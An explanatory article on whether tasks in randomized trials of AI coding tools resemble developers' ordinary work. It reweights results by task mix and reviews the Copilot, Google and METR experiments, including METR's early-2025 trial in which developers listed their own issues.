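# External validity of AI productivity experiments: do study tasks resemble developers' ordinary work?

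## What does it mean for study tasks to resemble ordinary work?

AI coding tools write, edit and explain code at a developer's request. Current ones are built on large language models and can often complete a whole task by themselves. To measure how much time these tools save, researchers run experiments in which developers do some tasks with AI and some without. Every experiment covers a limited set of tasks, people and tools, but its readers mostly care about developers' ordinary work. An experiment has external validity if its result carries over to that work.

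Much of that ordinary work follows a common routine. A software project keeps a list of issues, which are descriptions of work to be done, such as a bug to fix or a feature to add. A developer picks an issue, reads the relevant code, writes a change, tests it, and submits it as a pull request, which is a proposal to merge the change into the project's code. In code review, other developers then read the proposal, comment on it, often ask for corrections, and accept or reject it. Issues vary widely in how long they take. Correcting a misspelled word in an error message can take ten minutes, while fixing a bug that arises because two parts of the system interfere with each other can take three weeks, most of it spent finding the cause.

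In a randomized trial of an AI coding tool, the researchers decide who takes part and what counts as a task. They then randomly assign each developer or each task to an AI-allowed condition, where using AI is optional, or an AI-disallowed condition, where developers work without it. Finally, they compare how long the work takes in the two conditions.

*Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference* (Shadish, Cook and Campbell, 2002), the standard textbook on the subject, defines an effect as the difference between what happened and what would have happened otherwise. Nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, because a developer can't fix the same bug for the first time both with and without AI. But over enough tasks, a coin flip puts about the same proportion of hard ones in each condition, so the AI-disallowed tasks show roughly how long the AI-allowed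 tasks would have taken without AI.

The result is a time effect, the percentage change in completion time when AI is allowed. Negative means faster and positive means slower, so a task that takes 2 hours without AI and 1.4 hours with it has a time effect of -30%. Some researchers prefer the term uplift, which is how many times as productive a person is with AI. For the same task, the uplift is 2 divided by 1.4, or about 1.4x. A tool that slows people down has an uplift below 1x. The word suggests improvement, and Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, call it a misnomer because some of these studies find none.

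### Internal and external validity

In 1957, the psychologist Donald Campbell distinguished between an experiment's internal validity, which is whether the treatment made a difference in this specific instance, and its external validity, which is what other populations, settings and variables the effect generalizes to. He later suggested that he did this partly to correct an impression among students of the 1950s that randomization took care of every threat to an experiment. A study of AI coding tools is internally valid if it correctly measures the effect of AI on the tasks and people it contains. Random assignment helps a lot with that, but it doesn't make the tasks typical of developers' ordinary work.

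In Shadish and colleagues' later definition, external validity is whether a causal relationship holds over variations in persons, settings, treatments and outcomes. In an AI productivity experiment, the persons might be developers with ten years on a project, or new hires. The setting might be a volunteer project or a bank. The treatment is a particular version of an AI tool, which may be out of date by the time the paper appears. The outcome might be the hours a task takes, or how often the code breaks six months later.

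That scheme has no separate category for tasks. Where a trial randomizes issues, the issues are what the textbook calls units, the things that receive the treatment. Where all participants do one exercise that the researchers wrote, the exercise is better thought of as part of the setting. The textbook's distinction between random assignment and random selection applies in both cases. Random assignment determines which tasks in the study get AI, while random selection would draw the study's tasks from everything the developers do. Shadish and colleagues report that experiments combining the two are rare even when only people have to be selected, because they require a lot of money and control. The 16 AI studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with the people running them also recruited mainly by convenience, through partner organizations, social media or direct approaches.

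Study tasks need to resemble ordinary work only in the features that change how AI affects a developer's work. Shadish and colleagues treat threats to external validity as interactions, meaning that the size or direction of the effect depends on something that differs between the study and the place where someone wants to apply it. If AI cut completion time by 30% on every kind of task, a study could use any tasks and still find a 30% reduction. Task mix, the shares of different kinds and sizes of task in a body of work, matters only when the effect varies between those tasks and their shares in the study differ from their shares in ordinary work.

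Which features matter is an empirical question. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on AI across many occupations, offers one possible list. It sorts tasks by how much knowledge they require, how clear their goals are, how far they depend on other tasks, and how much context the worker needs. A task that scores high on at least three of the four counts as complex. The review classifies over 70% of experimental studies as using simple, well-defined tasks. It also finds productivity gains of roughly 20–60% in controlled trials, compared with 15–30% in field experiments. This is consistent with AI tools helping more on simple tasks, but it is weak evidence because the two groups of studies also differ in their workers, tools and measures of output, any of which could produce the gap.

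### Reweighting a result to other work

The dependence on task mix is simple enough to write down. Suppose the tasks in a study fall into several kinds. Let $e_k$ be the time effect for kind $k$, and $p_k$ the share of the study's tasks that are of that kind. The study's average time effect is then

$$E_{\text{study}} = \sum_k p_k\, e_k$$

Now take the target work, the work to which someone means to apply the result, and let $q_k$ be the share of kind $k$ there. If the effect for each kind is the same in both places, the average time effect in the target work is

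$$E_{\text{target}} = \sum_k q_k\, e_k$$

Reweighting means replacing the study's share of each type of task with the target's, while keeping the estimated effect for each type the same. This can change the average effect substantially. Suppose developers work on both code they know well and code they don't, and AI hinders them on familiar code but helps them on unfamiliar code.

| Kind of task | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Time effect | Share in study | Share in ordinary work |
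|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 2.0 | 2.4 | +20% | 80% | 40% |
| Unfamiliar | 2.0 | 1.4 | -30% | 20% | 60% |

The study's average is 0.8 × 20% plus 0.2 × (-30%), or +10%. For ordinary work, the average is 0.4 × 20% plus 0.6 × (-30%), or -10%. Without AI, 100 tasks take 200 hours in either mix. With AI, they take 220 hours in the study's mix and 180 in the ordinary one.

The draw was fair, the timing was accurate, and AI really did slow these developers down on these tasks. But a manager who banned the tool because of the "+10%" result would lose 20 hours in every 200. The effect changes sign when familiar tasks make up 60% of the work, so a reader who doesn't know whether the share of familiar tasks in the target work is above or below 60% can't tell whether AI helps there. Shadish and colleagues say this kind of reversal is usually the most important contingency. They argue that policymakers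 can accept a treatment that helps some groups more than others, but are less able to accept one that helps some and harms others.

For questions about total working time, the right weights are shares of the hours that the work would take without AI. The example gives both kinds of task the same length, so shares of tasks and shares of hours are equal. If unfamiliar tasks instead took 6 hours without AI and 4.2 with it, the time effect for those tasks would still be -30% and the average over the study's tasks would still be +10%, but the total for 100 tasks would fall from 280 hours to 276.

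### What the formula needs

To reweight a result, an analyst needs the effect for each kind of task. The overall figure of +10% isn't enough, because a tool that slows every task by 10% would produce the same figure as the tool in the example. Reweighting also makes the estimate less precise. If the example's study had 100 tasks, the 20 unfamiliar ones would carry 60% of the weight in the estimate for ordinary work. Assuming completion times are equally scattered in both kinds of task, the reweighted estimate would have twice the variance of the original, as if the study had contained only 50 tasks.

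The study must also include every kind of task in ordinary work. Suppose ordinary work is 40% familiar tasks, 40% unfamiliar tasks and 20% large redesigns, but the study had no redesigns. The first two kinds together contribute -4 percentage points to the overall effect on time. If AI halves the time for redesigns, the overall effect is -14%; if it increases that time by half, the overall effect is +6%. Reweighting the results can't determine which is correct, because the study has no data on redesigns.

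The formula also assumes that a familiar task in the study responds to AI in the same way as a familiar task outside it. This assumption fails if the labels are too coarse. Unfamiliar tasks could include both writing a small script in a new language and making sense of a stranger's undocumented code, and AI might help far more with one than with the other. The analyst also has to know the target shares, which requires a decent record of what developers do all day. A list of closed issues is a start, but plenty of work is never filed as an issue.

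### What researchers should report

The fullest advice on this for studies of AI is in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which contains 33 guidelines drawn largely from older fields. Its central recommendation on external validity is that researchers name the population, task, organizational context and AI implementation for which they expect a finding to hold, and the further evidence needed to extend it. They should report the population's level of expertise and experience with AI, and compare the people they wanted to study with the people they got. They should also describe the setting's location, supervision, technical infrastructure and timing, and say where the finding should not be applied.

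Claims can also follow a template. For the example, the claim would be something like this: "On tasks of which 80% were familiar to the developers, permission to use AI increased completion time by an estimated 10% over the study period, compared with working without it. Applying this result to work with a different share of familiar tasks requires additional evidence." A reader of this claim would be unlikely to ban the tool. A real claim would also include a confidence interval.

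Under the guidelines, researchers should compare the people in the study with the people they want to learn about, but none of the 33 guidelines calls for the same comparison between tasks. The closest is the advice to plan separate analyses for meaningful subgroups, which includes task characteristics among its examples. Those analyses would supply the $e_k$ in the formula but not the $q_k$. They would also need large samples, since the guidelines estimate that testing whether an effect differs between groups takes about four times the sample needed to test the main effect. The guidelines also acknowledge that no one has yet checked whether following them improves studies.

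### How a task mix goes wrong

In a set-task experiment, the researchers choose the tasks, and the usual risk is that they choose short, tidy problems that bear little resemblance to the open-ended work of professionals. Some of the practitioners who spoke to Paskov and colleagues proposed shared libraries of standard tasks. These would make studies easier to compare, but would bring them closer to ordinary work only if their tasks came from ordinary work. The alternative is an own-issue trial, in which developers list issues from their own projects before the random draw. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, used this design in its early-2025 trial. The tasks in an own-issue trial are real, but the mix of tasks depends on what the developers decide to list.

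Even when every task is real, the mix of task sizes can differ from that of ordinary work. If participants break a large issue into smaller ones to suit the study, the pieces count as separate small tasks, and the measured time may leave out the work of deciding how to divide the issue.

Omissions are harder to correct for. A developer who dreads doing an issue by hand may not submit it, given a one-in-two chance of having to do it without AI. If developers hold back a whole kind of task, the formula has no measured $e_k$ for that kind. If they hold back only the tasks of each kind where AI would have helped most, the measured $e_k$ understate how much AI helps. This bias is harder to notice because every kind is present and the shares may even look right.

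Observation can change how people do a task without changing which tasks are in the study. Shadish and colleagues classify such reactions under construct validity, because they consider people's reactions to an experiment part of the treatment it tests, while *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* places them under internal validity. Under either classification, the time effect stays the same if a developer works 10% faster under observation in both conditions, but changes if the developer speeds up in only one.

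All of this assumes that the target work is fixed. But developers may choose different tasks when they have AI, and then the shares $q_k$ depend on whether AI is available.

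## What can be learned when researchers set the task?

In a set-task experiment, every participant works on the same task, or the same few, so developers can't hold issues back or split them. Their completion times are also directly comparable, because no developer gets a harder bug than another. Researchers can run the same tests on everyone's code, so they know that the finished programs all do roughly the same thing.

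A study with one task, however, estimates only a single $e_k$ in the reweighting formula and provides no data on the others.

### The Copilot experiment

The best-known example, and one of the earliest, is *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023), which tested GitHub Copilot in May and June 2022, just before its general release. At that time Copilot suggested lines and whole functions as a programmer typed. Three of the four researchers worked for GitHub or its owner, Microsoft. The team hired 95 programmers through the freelancing site Upwork and randomly assigned 45 of them to use Copilot. The other 50 could use anything else they liked, including web searches.

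The task was to write a "toy HTTP server engine" in JavaScript. An HTTP server sends web pages to browsers that request them, but this one didn't have to use a network. It received a request as a string of text and returned the correct response as another string, such as the contents of a file, or the error code 404 if the file didn't exist. Participants began with a skeleton project, a page of instructions and twelve automatic tests, which they could read but not change. Researchers measured the time from when participants copied the project until they submitted a version that passed all twelve tests.

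Thirty-five people in each group finished the task. The Copilot group took 71 minutes on average and the group without it took 161, a 56% reduction in time, or a speedup of about 2.3x. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction is 21% to 89%.

Few developers spend their days on tasks like this one. It required no knowledge of an existing codebase, because there was hardly any existing code. The instructions listed which error code to return in each case, whereas someone who files a real bug report may not know what is wrong. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, the paper on METR's trial, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) add that a basic web server probably resembles much of the code that language models train on. If so, Copilot had in effect already been trained on many solutions. A programmer with a search engine could find some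 of them too, but would have to adapt them by hand.

The pay was also unusual. Participants earned $160 if they finished within 30 minutes, and the amount fell in steps to $20 for anyone who took more than 150 minutes. Peng and colleagues didn't study code quality, so freelancers had a strong incentive to stop as soon as the twelfth test passed. In a project with code review, a hasty solution can take its author more time later, which the experiment couldn't measure.

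The researchers chose a standardized task because it gave them a precise measure, and they warned that the benefits may differ for other tasks and languages. But they also said that a gain of this size across the American software workforce, which earned $464.8 billion in 2021, would have a notable effect on GDP. Four years after the trial, *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026) cites the 55.8% figure as part of consistent evidence that such tools are associated with higher productivity.

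### Tasks that an assistant could finish alone

*Significant Productivity Gains through Programming with Large Language Models* (Weber, Brandmaier and colleagues, 2024) used three tasks instead of one. Each lasted 15 minutes and required a short Python program. One program counted the words on a web page, another processed a table of car production figures, and the third filled in a PDF. The 24 participants, nine of whom developed software professionally, did one task with Copilot, one with a chatbot that ran on the language model GPT-3, and one with only a web browser. The researchers rotated the pairings so that no tool was always paired with the easiest task.

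Since few people would finish everything in 15 minutes, the study measured how many of the required features they completed per unit of time. Becker and colleagues put the increase with AI at 65%. If all the features took equally long, that corresponds to about 39% less time per feature.

When Weber and colleagues first tried out their tasks, they noticed that a participant could complete them entirely by handing the requirements to an AI assistant. They therefore split the instructions into small steps, some of which depended on earlier ones, and supplied starter code that participants had to extend. This got participants to engage with the code, but it also spared them from deciding how to divide the problem, which the researchers acknowledge is usually a key part of programming. They still consider the comparison valid, because the design removed the same amount of this work from every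 condition.

That is a good defense of the study's internal validity, but it doesn't help with external validity. AI may be more useful for writing the pieces than for deciding what the pieces should be. If so, the study overstates the benefit for work that includes both, even though it treated all three conditions alike. If AI is better at dividing problems than at solving them, the study understates the benefit.

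### A more realistic task at Google

Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, wanted a task of the kind Google's developers do regularly. In June and July 2024 they recruited 96 full-time Google engineers and asked half of them to use three AI features in the company's code editor. One completes code as the developer types, another adjusts pasted code to fit the surrounding code, and the third edits code in response to a written request. Participants received ten files with 474 lines of code and had to add a service that logs messages from a fictional product to Google's internal storage. They also had to update the build and test files and get all the tests to pass.

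*Creating benchmarkable components to measure the quality of AI-enhanced developer tools* (Paradis, Murillo and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up about the method, describes how Google's engineers chose this task and shortened it to fit participants' schedules. They started from the Copilot web server and looked for something that most of the company's back-end engineers could expect to do in their daily work. The task had to take less than 2.5 hours because participants had to block off the time in their calendars. The first version was too long for a 90-minute pilot session, so the team kept trimming it until three participants in a row finished in time without help, which took eight sessions.

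Of the 96 participants, 93 finished. They averaged 96 minutes with AI and 114 without, a difference of 16% that was statistically significant when tested on the logarithm of the times (p = 0.038). The better-known figure of 21% comes from a regression that adjusts for the engineers' seniority, daily coding hours and habitual use of AI tools. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 40% faster to 3% slower, so it is not statistically significant.

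This experiment was closer to ordinary work than the other two. The participants used their usual editor and their employer's infrastructure, and they had to change existing files. But they had never seen those files, so they were like someone who has just joined a team. The instructions also specified what to build and how to format the log. Paradis and colleagues concede that real work often has no obvious or definitive solution.

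| Experiment | Participants | Task | Time effect | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | 95 freelancers | Toy web server from a skeleton | -56% | 2.3x |
| Weber and colleagues | 24 people, mostly with degrees in progress or completed and no professional role | Three short Python programs | about -39% | 1.65x |
| Paradis and colleagues | 96 Google engineers | Logging service in unfamiliar code | -21% (adjusted) | 1.3x |

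The pattern in the table may mean that AI helps less as the task becomes more realistic, but these experiments can't establish that. Paradis and colleagues think the gap between their result and the Copilot one most likely comes from the participants, since freelancers on Upwork vary more in experience than Google's staff. The tools and pay also differed. Chance could account for some of the gap too, because the two confidence intervals overlap between 21% and 40%. To learn how much the task matters, researchers would have to give different tasks to the same kind of people with the same tool.

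### What the confidence interval leaves out

Google's researchers say they used only one task because having each engineer work both with and without AI would have required two tasks of similar complexity. The team could not manage to design two such tasks, and the study already took up to four hours of each participant's time.

The consequence is that the study's confidence interval covers uncertainty about people but not about tasks. Suppose the effect of AI varies between the tasks in the target work with a standard deviation of $\tau$, and completion times vary between people with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, both on a logarithmic scale. If researchers draw $m$ tasks at random from the target work and put $n$ people in each condition, the standard error for the average effect across that work is roughly

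$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{m} + \frac{2\sigma^2}{n}}$$

In the Google experiment, $\sigma$ was about 0.69 and $n$ was 48. The second term alone gives a standard error of 0.14, which matches the published regression. The published figure leaves out the first term, which a study with one task can't estimate.

Suppose $\tau$ is 0.2, so that AI's effect on a typical task is about 20% better or worse than average. The standard error then rises to 0.24, and the interval around the 21% estimate runs from 51% faster to 27% slower. Recruiting ten times as many engineers for the same task would reduce the standard error only to 0.20. Spreading the original 96 engineers evenly over ten tasks would reduce it to 0.15, if the analysis accounted for differences in task length. Researchers who care about ordinary work should therefore usually add tasks before adding engineers.

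Even the wider interval understates the uncertainty, because it assumes the tasks were drawn at random. Researchers choose tasks that fit into an afternoon and have a clear end point, and those features may change how much AI helps.

### The older argument about realism

Software engineering researchers were arguing about artificial tasks long before language models could write code. In 2002, Sjøberg, Anda and colleagues complained in *Conducting Realistic Experiments in Software Engineering* that many of the field's controlled experiments had students solve small pen-and-paper exercises in a classroom. They expected practitioners to dismiss such results as irrelevant. Controlled experiments were also rare. In *A Survey of Controlled Experiments in Software Engineering*, Sjøberg, Hannay and colleagues looked through 5,453 articles from 1993 to 2002 and found only 103 that reported controlled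 experiments in which people performed software engineering tasks.

The remedy in the 2002 paper would suit AI studies well. Researchers would first record what kinds of task people do in a real workplace, and how often, and then build a set of "benchmark tasks" that represents the whole. One of the team had already helped do this for software maintenance, using a study of 109 randomly sampled tasks. Such a set would supply the shares $q_k$ that the reweighting formula needs and would justify treating the tasks as a random draw.

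Sjøberg and colleagues also wanted longer tasks. They had paid 130 professionals to each spend a day on a software design experiment, and were considering hiring four teams to build the same system separately over about a month. They noted that four teams are too few for a statistical test. Longer tasks are more realistic, but researchers with a fixed budget must then use fewer people or fewer tasks.

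Magne Jørgensen, who co-wrote the 2002 paper, later defended artificial tasks. In *The Role of Deliberate Artificial Design Elements in Software Engineering Experiments* (2008), Hannay and Jørgensen argued that researchers had come to treat realism as a goal in itself. Their example is the demonstration that a feather and a lead ball fall at the same rate in a vacuum. The vacuum is artificial, but removing the air separates the effect of gravity from that of air resistance, and a physicist who understands both can then work out how things fall outside the laboratory.

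Researchers could do something similar in an AI experiment to find out how much of Copilot's advantage came from familiar training data. They could write a second version of the web server task for a communication protocol they had just invented, keeping the length and the number of tests the same, so that nobody could have published a solution. They could also hide the tests from half of the participants. Neither version would look like ordinary work, but the comparison would show which features of a task matter, which researchers need to know to apply a result to other settings. The Python experiment is already somewhat like this. It mainly compared two ways of presenting AI assistance, autocomplete and chat, and short, uniform tasks are less of a drawback for that purpose.

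Hannay and Jørgensen argue that artificial tasks can also show that an effect is possible. The Copilot experiment did this by showing that AI can save programmers a lot of time on at least one task. They also defend experiments under deliberately unfavorable conditions, because an effect that survives those should survive in easier ones. That argument doesn't apply to the Copilot experiment, because its web server task was short, fully specified and much published, which is about as favorable to AI as a programming task gets. AI could speed up that task a lot and still save little or no time on harder ones.

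Hannay and Jørgensen agree that a result is less useful when researchers use a small task only because they lack the resources for a real one.

### Comparing two models

In all three experiments, some people had to work without AI. METR has since tried a design in which everyone can use it. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 30, 2026) describes a pilot in which Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly gave each participant one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. Fine-tuning means training an existing AI model further on new data, and a faster script lets a researcher do more of it with the same computers.

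A script can nearly always be made a little faster, so this task has no natural end point. The pilot therefore compares how long the two groups took to reach the same level of performance. People working with Fable 5 needed roughly 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8x.

The design avoids a problem that damaged METR's late-2025 trial. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that more and more developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. But the 1.8x is the advantage of one model over another, while the uplift figures in the table compare AI with no AI.

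The pilot's comparison puts productivity with Fable 5 at about 1.8 times productivity with Opus 4.6, but it doesn't measure how either model compares with no AI. If people are 1.5 times as productive on this task with Opus 4.6 as they would be unaided, they are about 2.7 times as productive with Fable 5. If Opus 4.6 instead slows them to 0.5 times their unaided productivity, Fable 5 raises that to 0.9 times, which is still worse than working without AI. The second case is unlikely with current models, but comparing the two models can't rule it out. Adding a third group that works without AI would settle the question, but it would also bring back the problem that the design avoids by leaving that group out.

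The 1.8x speed-up also depends on the level of performance at which the groups are compared. Work on making a program faster tends to bring large gains early and small ones later. If the Opus group had cut the script's running time by 50% after 4.4 hours and by 52% after eight, and the Fable group had reached 52% after 4.4, the speed-up would be 1.8x even though the groups were only two percentage points apart at 4.4 hours. If gains were still coming quickly at that point, the same 1.8x would go with a much larger difference between the scripts. Someone who needs a script of a certain quality by a certain day cares about the time, but someone who will spend eight hours regardless cares more about the final running time.

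METR's eight-hour task is several times longer than the web server or the logging service, so it is closer in size to real research work. It is still typical of set tasks in that a participant can run the script, check the time and see immediately whether a change helped. Much of a researcher's job has no such measure, including deciding which model to fine-tune and why. A newer model might improve on an older one by more than 1.8x at that kind of work, or by much less.

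## Did the issues in METR's early-2025 trial resemble the developers' usual work?

In METR's early-2025 trial, sixteen experienced developers supplied issues from open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code. METR had previously tested AI systems mostly on tasks that a computer could grade, but Joel Becker, who led the trial with Nate Rush, wanted "maximally real tasks", as he said in a podcast interview, Complex Systems' *The great developer speed-up, with Joel Becker of METR*. AI made the developers 19% slower, which surprised nearly everyone, including them.

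### How the trial worked

METR asked each developer to list at least ten issues totaling 20 to 40 hours of work. The developers briefly described each issue, labeled it as a bug fix, a new feature, an exploration or a refactor (a reorganization of code that doesn't change what it does), and forecast how long it would take with and without AI.

METR then randomly assigned each issue to allow or forbid AI, nearly always with a simulated coin flip. Developers could work through their issues in any order. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, but they were free to use other tools or none. When they finished an issue, they submitted a pull request, made any changes the reviewer wanted, and reported how long they had actively worked before and after the review. They completed 246 issues, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without,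 averaging about two hours each.

The developers had to define their issues before the coin flip so that using AI couldn't change how their work was counted. Earlier experiments on real software work measured output by counting pull requests, lines of code, or commits (saved sets of changes). Becker and colleagues point out that AI can raise all of these counts without anyone getting more done. If a developer with AI submits one feature as three pull requests instead of one, the count triples, but the project still gains one feature. In METR's trial, the developer would have already listed that feature as one issue, so it would count once whether or not AI was allowed. Defining issues first also kept developers from picking easier issues for one condition than for the other.

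The trial did not control how much work developers did on each issue. Someone who plans to fix a bug may also tidy the surrounding code because AI makes that less tedious. Developers wrote 47% more code per hour of forecast work on AI-allowed issues, but that difference could be chance (p = 0.16), and AI-written code is often wordier. If extra work explained the slowdown, the slowdown should have been largest among developers who said AI had expanded the scope of their issues, but Becker and colleagues found a smaller slowdown in that group.

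### The result

To estimate the time effect, the researchers used a linear regression on the logarithm of completion time:

$$\log T_i = \alpha + \beta\,\text{AI}_i + \delta \log \hat{T}_i + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $T_i$ is the time that issue $i$ took, $\text{AI}_i$ is 1 if AI was allowed and 0 if it wasn't, and $\hat{T}_i$ is the developer's forecast of the time without AI. The last term, $\varepsilon_i$, is whatever the other terms don't explain. The time effect is $e^{\beta} - 1$.

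The regression includes the forecast because issues differ so much in size. A job that a developer expects to take four hours will usually take longer than one they expect to take twenty minutes, with or without AI, and accounting for this makes the estimate of $\beta$ more precise. It can't bias the estimate, because developers made their forecasts before they knew whether AI would be allowed. The adjustment also visibly changed the result, because the AI-allowed issues happened to be somewhat larger. Developers forecast that these would take an average of 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 for the others. The raw average times differ by 34%, while the regression gives +19%. METR (2026) reports the confidence interval as +2% to +39%.

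Because the regression uses logarithms, a short issue counts as much as a long one. If AI lengthened nine one-hour issues by 20% and halved the time for one ten-hour issue, total time would fall from 19 hours to 15.8, but a regression like this one would show a slowdown of about 10%. METR's slowdown doesn't seem to have arisen this way. The raw averages give long issues more weight, and they still show a slowdown of about 22% after dividing out the 9% difference in forecast length.

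### What the developers believed

Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had reduced it by 20%. The outside experts METR asked to predict the result were further off, with economists expecting a 39% reduction and machine-learning specialists 38%. If a job takes two hours by hand, it would take 1.6 hours with AI according to the developers' later estimate, but almost 2.4 hours according to the measured effect.

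This gap is odd because the measured slowdown comes from times the developers reported themselves. Those times seem to have been accurate, since on issues with usable screen recordings the slowdown is 24% using the developers' own times and 25% using the length of the recordings. So the developers knew roughly how long each issue had taken but misjudged how long it would have taken without AI. Becker told Complex Systems that self-reports of speedup are unreliable, though he was reluctant to conclude from one small experiment that they are systematically too optimistic.

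The developers were wrong about AI's average effect, but they were much better at comparing issues with each other. Their forecasts correlated fairly well with actual times (0.64 with AI allowed and 0.59 without). AI also slowed them less on issues where they had expected it to help more. It didn't slow them at all on the third of issues where they expected the most help, with forecast time savings of at least 33%. If developers can tell which issues suit AI, their choice of which issues to list can change the study's result.

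These figures describe tools from February to June 2025, and the developers completed most of the issues in February and March. By early 2026, METR thought AI was likely speeding developers up more than it had a year earlier, so +19% is not a suitable estimate for current tools. But METR's late-2025 trial also relied on developers to list their own issues, so whether such lists resemble ordinary work matters for both trials.

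### Evidence that the issues were ordinary

METR wanted the issues to be as close as possible to what the developers would have worked on without the study. After the developers had finished, METR staff interviewed them about how the study's tasks compared with their average task on the project. One developer called the issues "completely standard". Another said "there's nothing I did for this that I wouldn't have done otherwise." The main difference the developers mentioned was size, since METR had asked for issues that would take two hours or less where possible.

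The developers' estimates of how much time AI saved them differed from what the trial measured. This is a reason to be careful with anything they said about themselves, but less so with their judgments of whether the issues were typical. A developer can judge whether a bug fix was typical by remembering other bug fixes, but estimating the time AI saved requires imagining the same issue done without it.

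METR's staff also read the issues and judged them to be normal work for each project. Their judgment adds only a little evidence, because they had designed the study and knew the projects less well than the developers did.

The best evidence that the issues resembled ordinary work is that developers submitted their code through their project's usual system, where another developer typically reviewed it under the usual standards. About 12% of the issues had no review by the end of the study, but for the rest, the pull request had to satisfy someone who had no reason to care about METR's experiment.

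Code review shows that the work was real and useful to the project, but not that the mix of issues was typical. A developer could spend a month only correcting spelling and have every change accepted. A stronger test would compare the type and size of the issues each developer listed with those of the pull requests they had submitted over the previous year.

### What the lists left out

About half of the issues had no formal entry in the project's own records. The developers tracked them separately for the experiment, and METR's recruitment notice told them that it was fine to make a list specifically for the study. People who maintain a project keep many of their plans in their heads or in private notes, so a study restricted to filed issues would miss that part of their work. But for the unfiled half, an outsider can't check whether the developer had planned the work before METR contacted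 them.

The notice also asked for "relatively independent" items, because METR assigned each issue separately. Suppose a developer builds a new file format with AI and then has to write the code that reads it without AI. If the AI-written part is hard to follow, the second issue takes longer, which makes working without AI look slower. Keeping the issues independent prevents that, but a lot of ordinary development builds on earlier steps. Dependence on other tasks is also one of the four features that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues use to identify complex work. So the request for independent issues, which helps internal validity, may have made the issues simpler than usual.

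The largest omission is work other than resolving issues. Becker and colleagues give two examples, reviewing other people's pull requests and discussing design. The trial counted the time a developer spent responding to a review, but not the time anyone spent reviewing. If AI-written code takes longer to check, the data leave out the extra time reviewers spend on it.

### Denicola's backlog

How much these omissions matter depends on what the developer would otherwise have been doing. Domenic Denicola, for example, maintains jsdom, which reproduces much of a web browser in JavaScript so that programmers can test web pages without opening a real browser. He took over the project in 2012 and by 2025 was its only active maintainer. In recent years he had written little new code for it and had mostly responded to other contributors' pull requests.

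The study gave him a reason to put those aside. On weekends between mid-March and late April 2025, he spent about 31 hours on a backlog of 19 items, 17 of which are in METR's data. He updated the part of jsdom that interprets web addresses, replaced a borrowed package with his own code, and looked into why one test sometimes took over 70 seconds. For another item, he wrote tests for two dozen known bugs.

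The jsdom issues on Denicola's list were real work. People had reported many of them, and he had wanted to fix them. But without the study, he would probably have spent those weekends answering pull requests or not working on jsdom at all. The list was therefore a poor sample of the work he would otherwise have done that week, although it was a good sample of the work he wanted done.

METR's descriptions of the trial don't always separate work the developers would have done anyway from work they wanted to contribute. The stated aim was to use issues like those the developers would have worked on without the trial. But when Becker and colleagues defend the issues that had no formal entry, they say that all of them were work the developers wanted to contribute, which is a weaker standard. Denicola's issues meet that standard, but most were not work that Denicola would have done anyway.

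How useful the trial's issues are as a guide depends on the work being predicted. Denicola's issues are direct evidence of whether AI would help clear jsdom's backlog, at least for small items. The most-reported problems in jsdom came from whole subsystems that needed rebuilding, a much bigger job than most of what he listed. Predicting how AI would change a maintainer's total hours also requires knowing its effect on reviewing, which the trial didn't measure.

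The missing figure, the share of hours a maintainer spends on issues, can determine whether AI slows them down overall. If they spend 80% of their hours on issues and 20% on reviewing, a 19% slowdown on issues adds about 15% to their total time, and AI would have to cut reviewing time by 76% to offset it. If they spend 20% on issues and 80% on reviewing, the same slowdown adds less than 4%, and a 5% cut in reviewing time would offset it.

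Many participants may have been in Denicola's position to some degree. They didn't work on these projects full-time, and METR paid them $150 an hour. The payment probably made it possible for some of them to spend extra hours on their projects, and those hours would not have replaced any usual work.

### What other participants worked on

Quentin Anthony, who contributes to GPT-NeoX, a library for training language models, by contrast called the study "perfectly representative of my day-to-day" in Engineering Enablement's podcast interview *Unpacking METR's findings*. METR had asked him for issues he already planned to do, and he listed those he wanted to tackle over the next couple of months. So his issues come much closer than Denicola's to work he would have done anyway.

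He also tried to include a range of work, from documentation and tests to the low-level code that runs on graphics chips. He expected AI to finish some of the documentation in a single attempt and to be little use for the low-level code. Choosing issues for variety ensures that every kind of work appears, but not in the usual proportions. If a developer lists five documentation issues and five low-level ones, but normally does one documentation issue for every four low-level ones, documentation will make up half of that developer's issues in the study rather than the usual fifth.

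Before METR had published any results, two participants, Matthew Pickering and Sam Derbyshire, described their issues in a post from Well-Typed (2025), a consultancy for the Haskell programming language. They said the study required each of them to work on about 20 "small normal development tasks". Derbyshire fixed small bugs in GHC, the main Haskell compiler. Pickering worked on Cabal, a tool for building Haskell programs, and fixed every known case where version 3.14 of its command-line program had broken something that used to work.

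Pickering had unusually little choice over which issues went on his list. He took all the known bugs of one kind, those where a new version had broken an old feature, so he can't have favored ones that looked easy or well suited to AI. Projects also want to fix such bugs soon after a release. But the list covers a narrow kind of work, since finding out why a feature broke is different from designing it.

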